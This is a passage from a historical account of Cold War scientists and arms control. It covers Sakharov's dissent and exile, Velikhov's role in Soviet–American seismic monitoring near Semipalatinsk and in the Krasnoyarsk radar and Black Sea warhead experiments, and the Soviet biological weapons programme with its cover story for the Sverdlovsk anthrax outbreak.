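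Early in 1968 Sakharov began a much longer essay, "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom", and made no secret of it. A secretary at the weapons laboratory typed the manuscript, and a carbon copy went to the KGB. In June the laboratory's scientific director, Yuli Khariton, told him that the head of the KGB wanted him to withdraw it from circulation. According to his memoirs, Sakharov suggested that Khariton read it first. Khariton did, and told him that the content, rather than the style, was awful. Sakharov answered that the content reflected his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw the essay.

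The dissident Andrei Amalrik had meanwhile given a copy to a Dutch correspondent, who spent several hours dictating it to Amsterdam by telephone. The KGB apparently had no Dutch-speaking censor available. An editor at the New York Times at first thought the text was a fake, according to sakharov.space, but the paper printed it in full on 22 July. Publishers worldwide released more than 18 million copies in 1968 and 1969. The minister offered to let Sakharov declare that the essay had appeared without his permission and did not reflect his views. He refused, and in August the authorities permanently removed him from secret work.

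The essay repeated Sakharov's call for a moratorium on missile defence and cited an article that the American physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe had published in Scientific American that March. In June 1968, a month before the New York Times printed the essay, Soviet leaders agreed to begin the talks that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so the essay's fame abroad cannot explain their decision. They could have read the text earlier, since Brezhnev and the KGB had it, but Bonner accepted that there was no evidence it had influenced them.

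### An open society as a condition of security

Sakharov began the essay with two theses, which the Council of Europe reprints in a collection of his writings. The first is that division threatens mankind with destruction, because nuclear war, famine and pollution endanger every country and rival blocs cannot deal with them separately. The second is that society needs intellectual freedom, by which he meant freedom to receive and pass on information, to debate without fear, and to resist pressure from officials and prejudice.

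He connected the theses by arguing that governments would need scientific methods to deal with dangers on this scale, and that these methods depend on people being free to point out mistakes. Where officials control what people may read and say, mistakes go uncorrected, and demagogues can use "mass myths" to lead a country into dictatorship. He therefore asked Soviet leaders for a press law to end arbitrary censorship, an amnesty for political prisoners and the full truth about Stalin, as well as cooperation with the West. In the long run he hoped for "convergence", in which the capitalist and socialist systems would each adopt the other's better features.

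The more famous claim, that peace depends on human rights, came later. Sakharov's son-in-law Efrem Yankelevich, who represented him abroad, notes that the 1968 essay mentions human rights only in passing. Sakharov developed the idea in the early 1970s, when he feared that the West would trade with the Soviet Union and ask no questions about how it treated its people. Yankelevich finds three arguments for it in his writings:

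- A state that threatens its own citizens will threaten its neighbours.
- Citizens who have rights can supervise foreign policy and military spending, and will not let the government militarise the economy in peacetime.
- Free movement of people and information reduces mistrust and makes it harder to prepare for aggression in secret.

The argument from secrecy is the strongest. A government that controls travel and the press can hide a weapons programme, and foreigners have few ways of finding out. The other two arguments are too broad as general rules, because democracies have also built huge arsenals and started wars. Some agreements were also possible without an open Soviet society. Moscow signed the treaties of 1963 and 1972 while censoring newspapers and jailing dissidents, and the other side could check compliance with both largely from outside, using satellites and other instruments.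 Sakharov's argument matters most for dangerous work that instruments cannot detect.

### Gorky

After 1968 Sakharov worked on theoretical physics in Moscow, stood outside the courtrooms where dissidents were on trial, and publicised their cases. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in an interview with the New York Times, the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and Bonner shared his exile.

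He relied mainly on hunger strikes to put pressure on the authorities there. In 1981 he won permission for his daughter-in-law to leave the country this way. He later refused food for long periods so that Bonner could go abroad for heart surgery. The authorities repeatedly force-fed him before they gave in, and he suffered three heart attacks under the strain, as von Hippel (2017) recounts in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*.

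Even so, his views on nuclear weapons reached the West. In 1983, according to Time's *Soviet Dissident Andrei Sakharov joins the debate*, he "somehow conveyed" a long open letter on arms control to the American physicist Sidney Drell. Much of his advice from exile would have annoyed Western peace campaigners as well as the Kremlin. He urged the West to spend more on conventional forces, so that it would no longer need nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack in Europe. He also thought Moscow was unlikely to give up its medium-range missiles before the West deployed similar ones, which no scientist approved by the Soviet government could have told foreigners. NATO did deploy its missiles first, from late 1983, and in 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to scrap both kinds.

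Gorbachev phoned Sakharov in Gorky in December 1986 and told him he could return to Moscow. Sakharov replied that all political prisoners should be released too. He arrived in Moscow on 23 December. At their first meeting, in January 1988, he handed Gorbachev a list of prisoners, and a year later he could say that most prisoners of conscience were free.

### The Moscow forum of February 1987

Sakharov returned from exile during a deadlock over arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and President Reagan had come close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear missiles. But Gorbachev offered the cuts only as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop space-based missile defences. Reagan refused to limit SDI, so the summit ended without an agreement on cuts.

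A large international scientists' forum on disarmament met in Moscow from 14 to 16 February 1987. Von Hippel had organised it with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy who advised Gorbachev. Sakharov expected the government to use his presence for propaganda, but decided that the chance to speak publicly after years of silence was worth it. He published his speeches in full in *Of Arms and Reforms*.

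He proposed untying the package by cutting the missiles now and settling the argument about SDI later. He first explained that SDI would not work because the Soviet Union could destroy the space stations with antisatellite weapons or mines, and could confuse or overwhelm the system with decoys and extra warheads. He called it a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

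The serious objection was that SDI might be useless against the existing Soviet force but good enough against a much smaller one, so the United States could deploy it after the Soviet Union had cut its missiles. Sakharov expected SDI to lose its support in America once cuts were under way, and Congress to block deployment. If he was wrong, he argued, the Soviet Union could stop cutting and build mobile missiles and antisatellite weapons, spending no more than it would have spent on continuing the arms race. Untying the package was therefore at worst about as bad as keeping it, and likely to turn out much better.

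Velikhov and another Soviet participant argued against Sakharov at length. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported his criticism of SDI but omitted his proposal to untie the package. A room full of foreigners had heard him make the proposal, so the censors could keep it only from Soviet readers.

### Whether Sakharov changed Gorbachev's mind

On 26 February the Politburo decided to separate the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe from the rest of the package, and Gorbachev announced this two days later. In December he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Sakharov may deserve credit, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

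There is some evidence for this. Gorbachev wrote later that year that the forum had greatly impressed him and that he had discussed its results with the Politburo before the decision. Von Hippel had presented Sakharov's recommendations to Gorbachev in a speech at the Kremlin. Gorbachev also received a KGB transcript of a conversation on 11 February in which Sakharov discussed the same proposal at his flat with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists. Someone had underlined parts of it. In a talk for the Program on Science and Global Security (2000), von Hippel guessed that the head of the KGB sent the transcript because the Politburo had quarrelled bitterly over letting Sakharov return.

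But the underlined passages von Hippel describes are about the design of Soviet warheads, the large share of them on silo-based missiles, and Sakharov's chances of travelling abroad. Gorbachev's published tribute is to the forum in general. Von Hippel helped to run the forum and has some stake in how important it seems, but he acknowledges that others were arguing for the same step.

The idea was not new in Moscow. Evangelista quotes Stone telling Soviet listeners there in April 1985 that once disarmament began, Star Wars, as critics called SDI, would lose its political support. Stone repeated the argument in Sakharov's flat, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. This was probably true, since The Scientist's *Sakharov and SDI* reports that he had already discussed SDI with Yankelevich by telephone on 30 December.

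Others were closer to the decision. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum after a visit by prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance. The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents, calls it the most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev argued mainly from American and European public opinion. Velikhov's group had already convinced Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI for a tenth of what it would cost the Americans. At the Politburo meeting Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, who had little sympathy for dissidents, suggested taking the medium-range missiles out of the package, though he admitted that this was a step backwards.

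Soviet generals had also wanted those missiles out of Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton trace Gorbachev's disarmament plan of January 1986 to the General Staff in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The plan's first stage already included removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev's step in February 1987 was also smaller than Sakharov's proposal, which would have freed the cuts in long-range missiles as well.

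Sakharov therefore probably did not cause the decision. At most he strengthened a case Gorbachev was already hearing from people he trusted more. He may also have made the concession easier to defend, because the country's best-known critic had just publicly called it safe. Velikhov argued against Sakharov at the forum, but his own group's advice had removed the main reason for keeping the package.

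### Yuri Orlov and the less protected

Sakharov's fame and his work on the bomb protected him for years. When the authorities let him into a political trial in 1970, he assumed they did so because of his past services. The defendant, the mathematician Revolt Pimenov, got five years of exile for lending friends uncensored books and papers. The astrophysicist Kronid Lyubarsky later got five years' imprisonment on a similar charge.

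Yuri Orlov, a specialist in particle accelerators, lost his job in Moscow in 1956 after calling for democracy at a party meeting. In May 1976 he founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected evidence on whether the Soviet government was keeping the human rights promises it had made in the 1975 Helsinki accords. This was a form of verification by citizens inside the country. The police arrested him in February 1977, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile for anti-Soviet agitation. He served the whole camp term and was in Siberia when, in October 1986, the Soviet government deported him to the United States under a deal that also settled the case of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist whom the KGB had arrested. Unlike Sakharov, Orlov had no secret knowledge or weapons work to give him leverage, and he spent more than nine years in prison,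 camp and exile for openly doing what Sakharov had said a safe world required.

### Boycott or contact

Foreign scientists disagreed about what to do for such colleagues. Sakharov wanted Western governments to attach conditions to cooperation. In 1974 he wrote to Brezhnev and President Nixon that they would "doom it to sterility" if they avoided humanitarian problems, according to *Letters and Statements, July 1974* (1974) in the underground Moscow bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events. By Yankelevich's account, Sakharov thought pressure would work only if the West was united, kept it up and was ready for Soviet retaliation.

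In 1973, 150 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health threatened to stop cooperating unless Soviet Jewish scientists could emigrate. That September, the US National Academy of Sciences made a similar threat over the treatment of Sakharov. The Academy's threat "amazed observers", according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It may explain why Sakharov stayed at liberty for another six years, but his fame and his value to the state may explain that equally well.

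After Orlov's conviction, physicists in Berkeley, California, formed a group called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky. Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and member of Orlov's group, had received a thirteen-year sentence. The Berkeley physicists asked scientists to pledge to stop their own exchanges with the Soviet Union. More than 2,000 Americans had signed by 1979, and after Sakharov's exile the total grew to several thousand scientists in dozens of countries. In February 1980 the National Academy suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension, but it did not forbid individual visits. The National Academy also set up CISAC in 1980 for its private arms control talks, so its leaders evidently considered some contacts too important to give up.

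Boycotters argued that exchanges gave the Soviet government prestige and technology, and that scientists who carried on as usual were telling it that prisoners did not matter. Their opponents replied that a boycott would first hurt the Soviet scientists who most wanted foreign contact, and that nuclear danger made it reckless to stop talking. FAS campaigned hard for Sakharov but thought the cuts to exchanges went too far. The Soviet government nonetheless refused FAS's director a visa in 1980.

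The boycott had no quick effect on the prisoners named in it. Orlov served his full camp term, Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange in February 1986, and Sakharov spent almost seven years in Gorky. All three were freed only after Gorbachev came to power. The security services all but crushed the human rights movement in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the scientists' protest was at its height. Yankelevich believes that publicity abroad still prevented some arrests, because officials had to consider the reaction, but he concedes that nobody had researched how well Western pressure worked. Pressure seems to have worked best for small, specific requests, such as Bonner's trip for surgery. When Stone passed on an invitation to America in 1987, Sakharov answered that he would not get permission without very strong foreign pressure, and that so much effort would be out of proportion to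 the goal.

The case for contact rests largely on what Velikhov's group told Gorbachev about SDI. Stone and von Hippel had been meeting that group since November 1983, but Soviet scientists may have reached the same conclusions without them. The two policies also overlapped too much to separate their effects. For example, an FAS delegation that visited Moscow in 1983 as guests of the Soviet Academy brought back an interview with Bonner, which the newsletter printed alongside its report on the trip.

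## Soviet and American scientists at the nuclear test sites, 1983–1989

While thousands of American scientists boycotted Soviet exchanges, CISAC's members kept meeting Soviet colleagues in private. Those meetings helped American seismologists gain permission to set up instruments in July 1986 about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. The two governments had failed to agree on such an arrangement in nearly thirty years of talks about nuclear testing. The Soviet military had opposed the idea, and the Reagan administration, which wanted no test ban, kept government seismologists from taking part.

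### Velikhov and his two committees

Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy vice president who later argued with Sakharov at the Moscow forum, arranged this. He was a fusion physicist who also worked on powerful lasers. Around 1980 the party leadership had him help review a plan to put missile interceptors in orbit, and the reviewers rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable. According to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), he became chairman in 1982 of the Soviet committee that met CISAC. CISAC's members included Panofsky, Garwin and other physicists who had advised Washington on nuclear weapons.

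The two committees met about twice a year. Velikhov told Metta Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that the Washington meeting of March 1983 mattered most. The scientists chose to work on three subjects: a ban on weapons in space, a complete ban on nuclear tests, and an end to making nuclear material for weapons, along with the dismantling of warheads. Velikhov also remembered that a week before President Reagan announced SDI, he warned the Americans that space-based missile defence might come back, and they told him it never would.

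Velikhov responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. It belonged to the Academy, but he set it up as a separate body because the Federation of American Scientists and a similar group did not want to deal with the official Academy. His deputy was Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Academy's Space Research Institute and later succeeded him as chairman. Sagdeev led several of the studies behind the committee's later advice to Gorbachev on SDI, and they recommended against building a Soviet version.

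The Americans who visited this committee did not know at first whether their hosts had any influence. "We had never heard of Gorbachev," von Hippel recalls in *Citizen Scientist* (2019), his interview with Tomoko Kurokawa. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev was running the country and Velikhov was one of his close advisers. Velikhov's rise was lucky for the Americans, and they could benefit from it because they already knew him.

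### An agreement in six days

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused. American officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and did not need more, and that they might be cheating with small ones.

That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) quotes his speech: "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." Yet Velikhov told Spencer that he had already discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff.

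Von Hippel found three potential Western partners. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, dropped out because it could not monitor a moratorium that the United States had not joined. The Reagan administration would not let a seismologist from the US Geological Survey take part. That left Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

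On 22 May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Cochran proposed that NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site. Velikhov talked to his colleagues and sought government approval over the weekend. On 28 May he and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed the agreement. Cochran (1987) recounts in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC then raised about $1 million in three weeks. DeWind's connections in the administration helped with the export permits. The American team landed in Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July. Two more were working by the end of August.

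Accounts differ on how far Velikhov acted without his government's approval. The defence ministry objected that the stations would be too close to the test site, and Velikhov recalled the words "high treason" being used. He told Spencer that a Politburo meeting ended with calls for more study, and that Gorbachev then said to him, "Okay, you follow the discussion," which he took as permission to continue. In von Hippel's version, which also came from Velikhov, Gorbachev suggested calling off the project and Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

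In a resolution of 9 July 1986 (*CPSU CC Resolution*), the Central Committee approved the project, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side, and told its propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report. It was acting on a memorandum of 25 June from six senior figures, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister. The Americans reached Kazakhstan only on the day of the resolution, so if the Politburo did hesitate after they arrived, it cannot have hesitated for long. Velikhov may well have gone further than his permission in May and June, but the party officially backed the project by the time the first instruments were running.

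Velikhov nevertheless told reporters that month that the project was non-governmental, according to the press report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons, but that he could still do valuable experiments.

### Why the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan

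The stations could show that nobody was testing in secret. They could also help settle an older dispute over whether the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons (the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT). The US Senate had never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would keep to it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation", based on an interpretation of seismograms that could be disputed.

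An underground explosion sends compression waves through the earth. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at a distant station, correct for the distance, and take the logarithm to get the magnitude. Each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as high. They then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. American seismologists had fitted their formula mainly to tests in Nevada.

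The rock under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave almost undiminished. Velikhov compared Nevada to a children's sandbox. Two published formulas illustrate the difference. The first is Murphy's for Nevada (1981), and the second is by Ringdal and colleagues for Semipalatinsk (1992). Y is the yield in kilotons.

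- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

If the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum, the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67. That gives a yield of about 470 kilotons for a legal test, roughly three times the true figure.

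American officials avoided part of this mistake by subtracting a correction from Soviet magnitudes before estimating the yield. They had raised the correction several times over the previous decade as new evidence came in, but its size was still disputed. In this example, the same 150-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada, so the right correction is 0.4. With a correction of only 0.2, the test would still look like 260 kilotons. An error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimate by about a third.

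Each site therefore has to be calibrated by recording explosions of known size there. The joint team set off chemical explosions near the Soviet site, and the stations recorded one of only about ten tons from 255 kilometres away. Cochran described another method that used American tests. A wave loses as much strength going from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it would going the other way. By comparing the Kazakh recordings of Nevada tests with those from well-calibrated stations elsewhere, seismologists could work out how much the rock near the Soviet site weakened the waves.

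Calibration would make estimates of a test's explosive yield considerably less uncertain. The US State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, thought that newer methods and a calibrated site could reduce this to a factor of 1.3, or about 115 to 195 kilotons (*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, 1988).

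The agency also concluded that the Soviet Union had been keeping to the 150-kiloton limit. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests might appear to exceed it, but so did about as many American tests when analysts measured them the same way. Some estimates above the limit are normal when a country tests right up to it. Velikhov credited the joint project with settling the question, which seems too generous, since the agency relied mostly on statistical studies. Some of these were by Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that had reported its conclusion to the Senate by February 1987. The agency expected the data from Kazakhstan to improve the correction later.

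### Sealed instruments and refused visas

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. To satisfy the military, the 1986 agreement required the stations to shut down if testing resumed. A few days before each test, an official flew to each station and sealed the instruments, and he was supposed to return the day after the test to unseal them. Transport was so poor that at first the stations lost about half their working time.

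Cochran argued that the arrangement was still useful, because the stations existed to catch secret tests and NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider had ever had. He was right, but a host that can switch off the instruments can also cheat while they are off. The project therefore demonstrated the technique but not a working verification system. A treaty would have had to forbid the host from touching the instruments.

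The Soviet seismologists had more trouble getting to Nevada than the Americans had getting to Kazakhstan. NRDC invited five of them for September 1986. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then barred them from the proposed station sites unless they watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a rival method the administration favoured, which measured yield with a cable buried close to the bomb. The Soviet government refused to let them attend. They were allowed seven days in the United States, went to California, and chose the three Nevada sites with their hosts from slides, rock samples and maps.

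Cochran was appalled that American scientists could travel and work more freely in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists could in the United States. He was speaking only of this project, but it shows that an open society can also block a channel for cooperation. By Velikhov's account, the impasse ended with help from Charles Wick, who ran the US government's information agency. When Wick visited him in Moscow, Velikhov complained that the State Department was blocking a private initiative. Wick told him to write to Reagan and carried the letter back himself. Soviet seismologists finally worked in Nevada in 1988.

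### A radar, a laser and a warship

Velikhov used the same method on other secrets. The Pentagon claimed that lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile defence test site in Kazakhstan, could attack satellites. Velikhov advised Gorbachev but could not open the site on his own authority, so on 7 February 1987 he proposed that Gorbachev invite Americans to see it. Party staff advised against it because visitors would notice how old the equipment was, and the Central Committee refused on 12 February. The journalist David Hoffman found the papers and describes them in *The Glasnost tours* (2010).

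Velikhov had more luck that September with a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because one further inland could help to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland. Velikhov brought three members of the US House of Representatives to see it, with staff, journalists and NRDC experts, and no one stopped them from taking more than 1,000 photographs. They saw that the building could not withstand a nearby nuclear explosion and that the radar's wavelength was too long for directing a battle, so it was an early-warning radar, but its location violated the treaty.

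Experts on both sides already knew this. The CIA correctly identified the radar's purpose in a secret report of June 1986, and that December a Central Committee official admitted in an internal memorandum that it broke the treaty. The visit mattered because it informed Congress and the press. In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but the Americans insisted on demolition. Shevardnadze did not publicly admit the violation until 1989. Velikhov seems to have opened the site partly to defend the radar. He was displeased that his government had not used the visitors' findings to argue that the radar broke the letter of the treaty but not its purpose.

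The boldest demonstration took place off Yalta on 5 July 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on American cruise missiles carried by ships, and the Americans replied that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from an ordinary one without intrusive inspection. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the cruiser Slava for a day, with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in its launcher. Yuli Khariton, Sakharov's former superior, objected, and the navy rehearsed for weeks because it feared the Americans would learn too much about the warhead.

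Plutonium gives off neutrons as some of its atoms split spontaneously. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes Sovietnik, the Soviet physicists' helicopter-mounted neutron detector. It detected the warhead from up to 70 metres away. American and Soviet scientists also used detectors held close to the launcher to measure the warhead's gamma rays, whose energies reveal which kinds of uranium and plutonium are inside. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had already flown the helicopter system over American warships.

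The experiment showed that inspectors could find a warhead in an exposed launcher. Finding one that a navy had shielded or stored below deck would be much harder, though Velikhov argued that shielding existing ships would cost billions. The US Navy opposed such inspections altogether. Three days after the experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to Sary Shagan after all. Von Hippel called the site "a relic" and found that its lasers were no stronger than those sold to Western factories.

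### What followed in Washington

The first effect was in Congress, where Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan on 8 August 1986. He and Christopher Paine, a congressional staffer who had been at the Moscow workshop, were working on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. The House passed it that month.

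The recording helped Markey answer the old objection that the Soviets would never allow proper monitoring. Talks on underground tests had failed in the early 1960s partly because Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year. Now Americans were living beside the test site. But the House was also responding to Gorbachev's year-old moratorium, and many voters had been calling for a nuclear weapons freeze since the early 1980s. The project probably won some votes, though it is impossible to say how many.

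The monitoring's effect on Soviet policy is harder to establish. Gorbachev had already stopped testing when Velikhov made his proposal in Copenhagen. By the spring of 1986 he was under pressure to start again, and the monitoring gave him a reason to wait, so it may have helped prolong the moratorium. But the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed within eight months of the first station's opening. Velikhov's clearest contribution was to turn Gorbachev's general offer of openness into a concrete arrangement for specific foreigners to bring specific instruments.

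Supporters of a ban needed six more years to win over the Senate. The law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992 allowed up to 15 more tests, for the safety and reliability of warheads, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. It also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the Semipalatinsk site had closed, so the seismic recordings from 1986 were at most one cause of the law among several. There is still some connection, because Paine and Markey had used the recordings to build support for a ban long before one could pass.

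The fullest accounts come from the participants, above all Velikhov, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who write partly to encourage younger physicists to try something similar. Evangelista, who was not involved, also lists limits on testing and the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes or partial successes of scientists and activists who worked across borders. Two Russian authors, Amramina and Pilipenko, go further in *Советско-американский проект*, a study of the monitoring agreement, and conclude that non-state organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The term "non-state" fits NRDC better than the Soviet Academy, because the Central Committee had approved, staffed and advertised the Academy's part in the project.

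Cochran thought Velikhov had taken a considerable political risk, but Velikhov's career did not visibly suffer. When he wrote about science and disarmament for Physics Today in 1989, he was still a vice president of the Academy. He also ran the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, and sat on the Central Committee.

Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by the United States and eight other countries. Since 1998, however, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

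## Soviet biological weapons: when scientists helped to conceal a programme

In 1986, the Soviet Union was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme ever known. Anthrax had escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and caused a deadly outbreak, but that year Soviet doctors told Americans that tainted meat was the cause, and several eminent American scientists found them convincing. At the same time, Soviet physicists were helping other Americans set up seismometers near a nuclear test site.

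The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then helped to negotiate the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that, at about the time the Americans stopped, the Soviet government decided to build a large programme around the new techniques of genetic engineering.

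### Weapons work under civilian titles

In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an agency that looked like a civilian producer of medicines. Its institutes developed microbes for use as weapons, including strains that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, some 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his estimate that the whole programme employed about 70,000 people, including roughly 15,000 at military institutes, 10,000 at the Ministry of Agriculture who worked on weapons against crops and livestock, and hundreds at the institutes of the Academy of Sciences.

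The Academy's contribution was small in numbers, but it gave the work scientific standing. One of the programme's sponsors was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a vice president of the Academy in 1974 and directed its Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow. He was also president of the Federation of European Biochemical Societies from 1984 to 1986, so Western biochemists knew him as a leading colleague. Outsiders had no way to check the Wall Street Journal's 1984 allegation, relayed in ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, that three laboratories under his direction were studying military uses of genetics.

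A biological weapons programme is much easier to disguise as civilian work than a nuclear one. A nuclear test produces a shock wave that other countries can record, but a biological weapons programme uses the same fermenters, freezers and trained microbiologists as a vaccine factory. In 1986 the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg told Soviet colleagues that medical research needs almost the same tools as weapons research, and that the Biological Weapons Convention is vague about how much of a microbe a country may produce, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1986) record of their meeting. John Steinbruner, a political scientist in his delegation, concluded that a ban had to address intentions, which satellites cannot detect, instead of capabilities.

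### The tainted-meat account

The anthrax outbreak took place in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Early in 1980 a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt reported an explosion at a military site, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. When the US embassy asked for an explanation, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths and distrusted the intelligence, which was mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors.

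Meselson wanted to question Soviet experts himself. In 1986 Martin Kaplan, secretary-general of Pugwash, which had long been interested in a biological weapons ban, passed his request to a Soviet ambassador. That August Meselson met four doctors in Moscow who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records their account.

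According to the Soviet account, the outbreak began with a shortage of fodder. A plant outside the city made animal feed from slaughterhouse waste and grain, and was supposed to sterilise it. But the workers took no pressure readings, and moved raw and sterilised material in the same wheelbarrows. A contaminated batch of 29 tons went on sale on 25 March, livestock fell ill, and their owners sold the meat illegally. The doctors reported 96 patients. They said that all 17 with anthrax of the skin survived, but 64 of the 79 with intestinal anthrax died.

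The account was easy to believe. Anthrax was common in the region, with 156 known outbreaks among animals between 1949 and 1978. The account also embarrassed Soviet officials, which made it sound honest. The doctors really had treated the patients, and they could produce warning leaflets from April 1979 and colour photographs of autopsies, which showed bleeding in the intestines and apparently undamaged lungs. In October 1986, Lederberg questioned Vladimir Nikiforov, who had organised the treatment, and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya. Lederberg (1986) wrote in private notes afterwards that he had "very little doubt" they had managed an epidemic of intestinal anthrax.

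There were some warning signs. In August the doctors had told Meselson that no household had more than one case. In October Nikiforov said that perhaps ten families had, and the American record listed this as new information without noting the contradiction. He also said he had never heard of Kashino, which émigrés had said was in the path of a cloud of spores.

In April 1988 Nikiforov and two colleagues presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called it "plausible and consistent" with what experts knew from earlier outbreaks. He urged the next American administration to review the US government's version. President Reagan had told Congress in December 1987 that the Soviet account did not fit the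 information his government had. Outside scientists could question the Soviet doctors, but they could not check most of the American intelligence because it was secret.

### What the academies' talks detected

Lederberg met Nikiforov at the first of four meetings on biological weapons that the American and Soviet academies held between 1986 and 1989. That meeting was at Ovchinnikov's institute. Ovchinnikov was abroad, but he had asked one of his scientists, Evgeny Sverdlov, to lead the Soviet delegation. A subgroup of CISAC represented the American side at the four meetings.

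Most of the Soviet delegates were prominent civilian scientists, and they said privately that officials had briefed them on Sverdlovsk only for this meeting. One virologist said he was glad to learn that the convention existed. The defence ministry's representative said nothing. The two delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons were dangerous and had no rational use for a superpower, and Steinbruner remarked that the problem lay almost entirely in the future.

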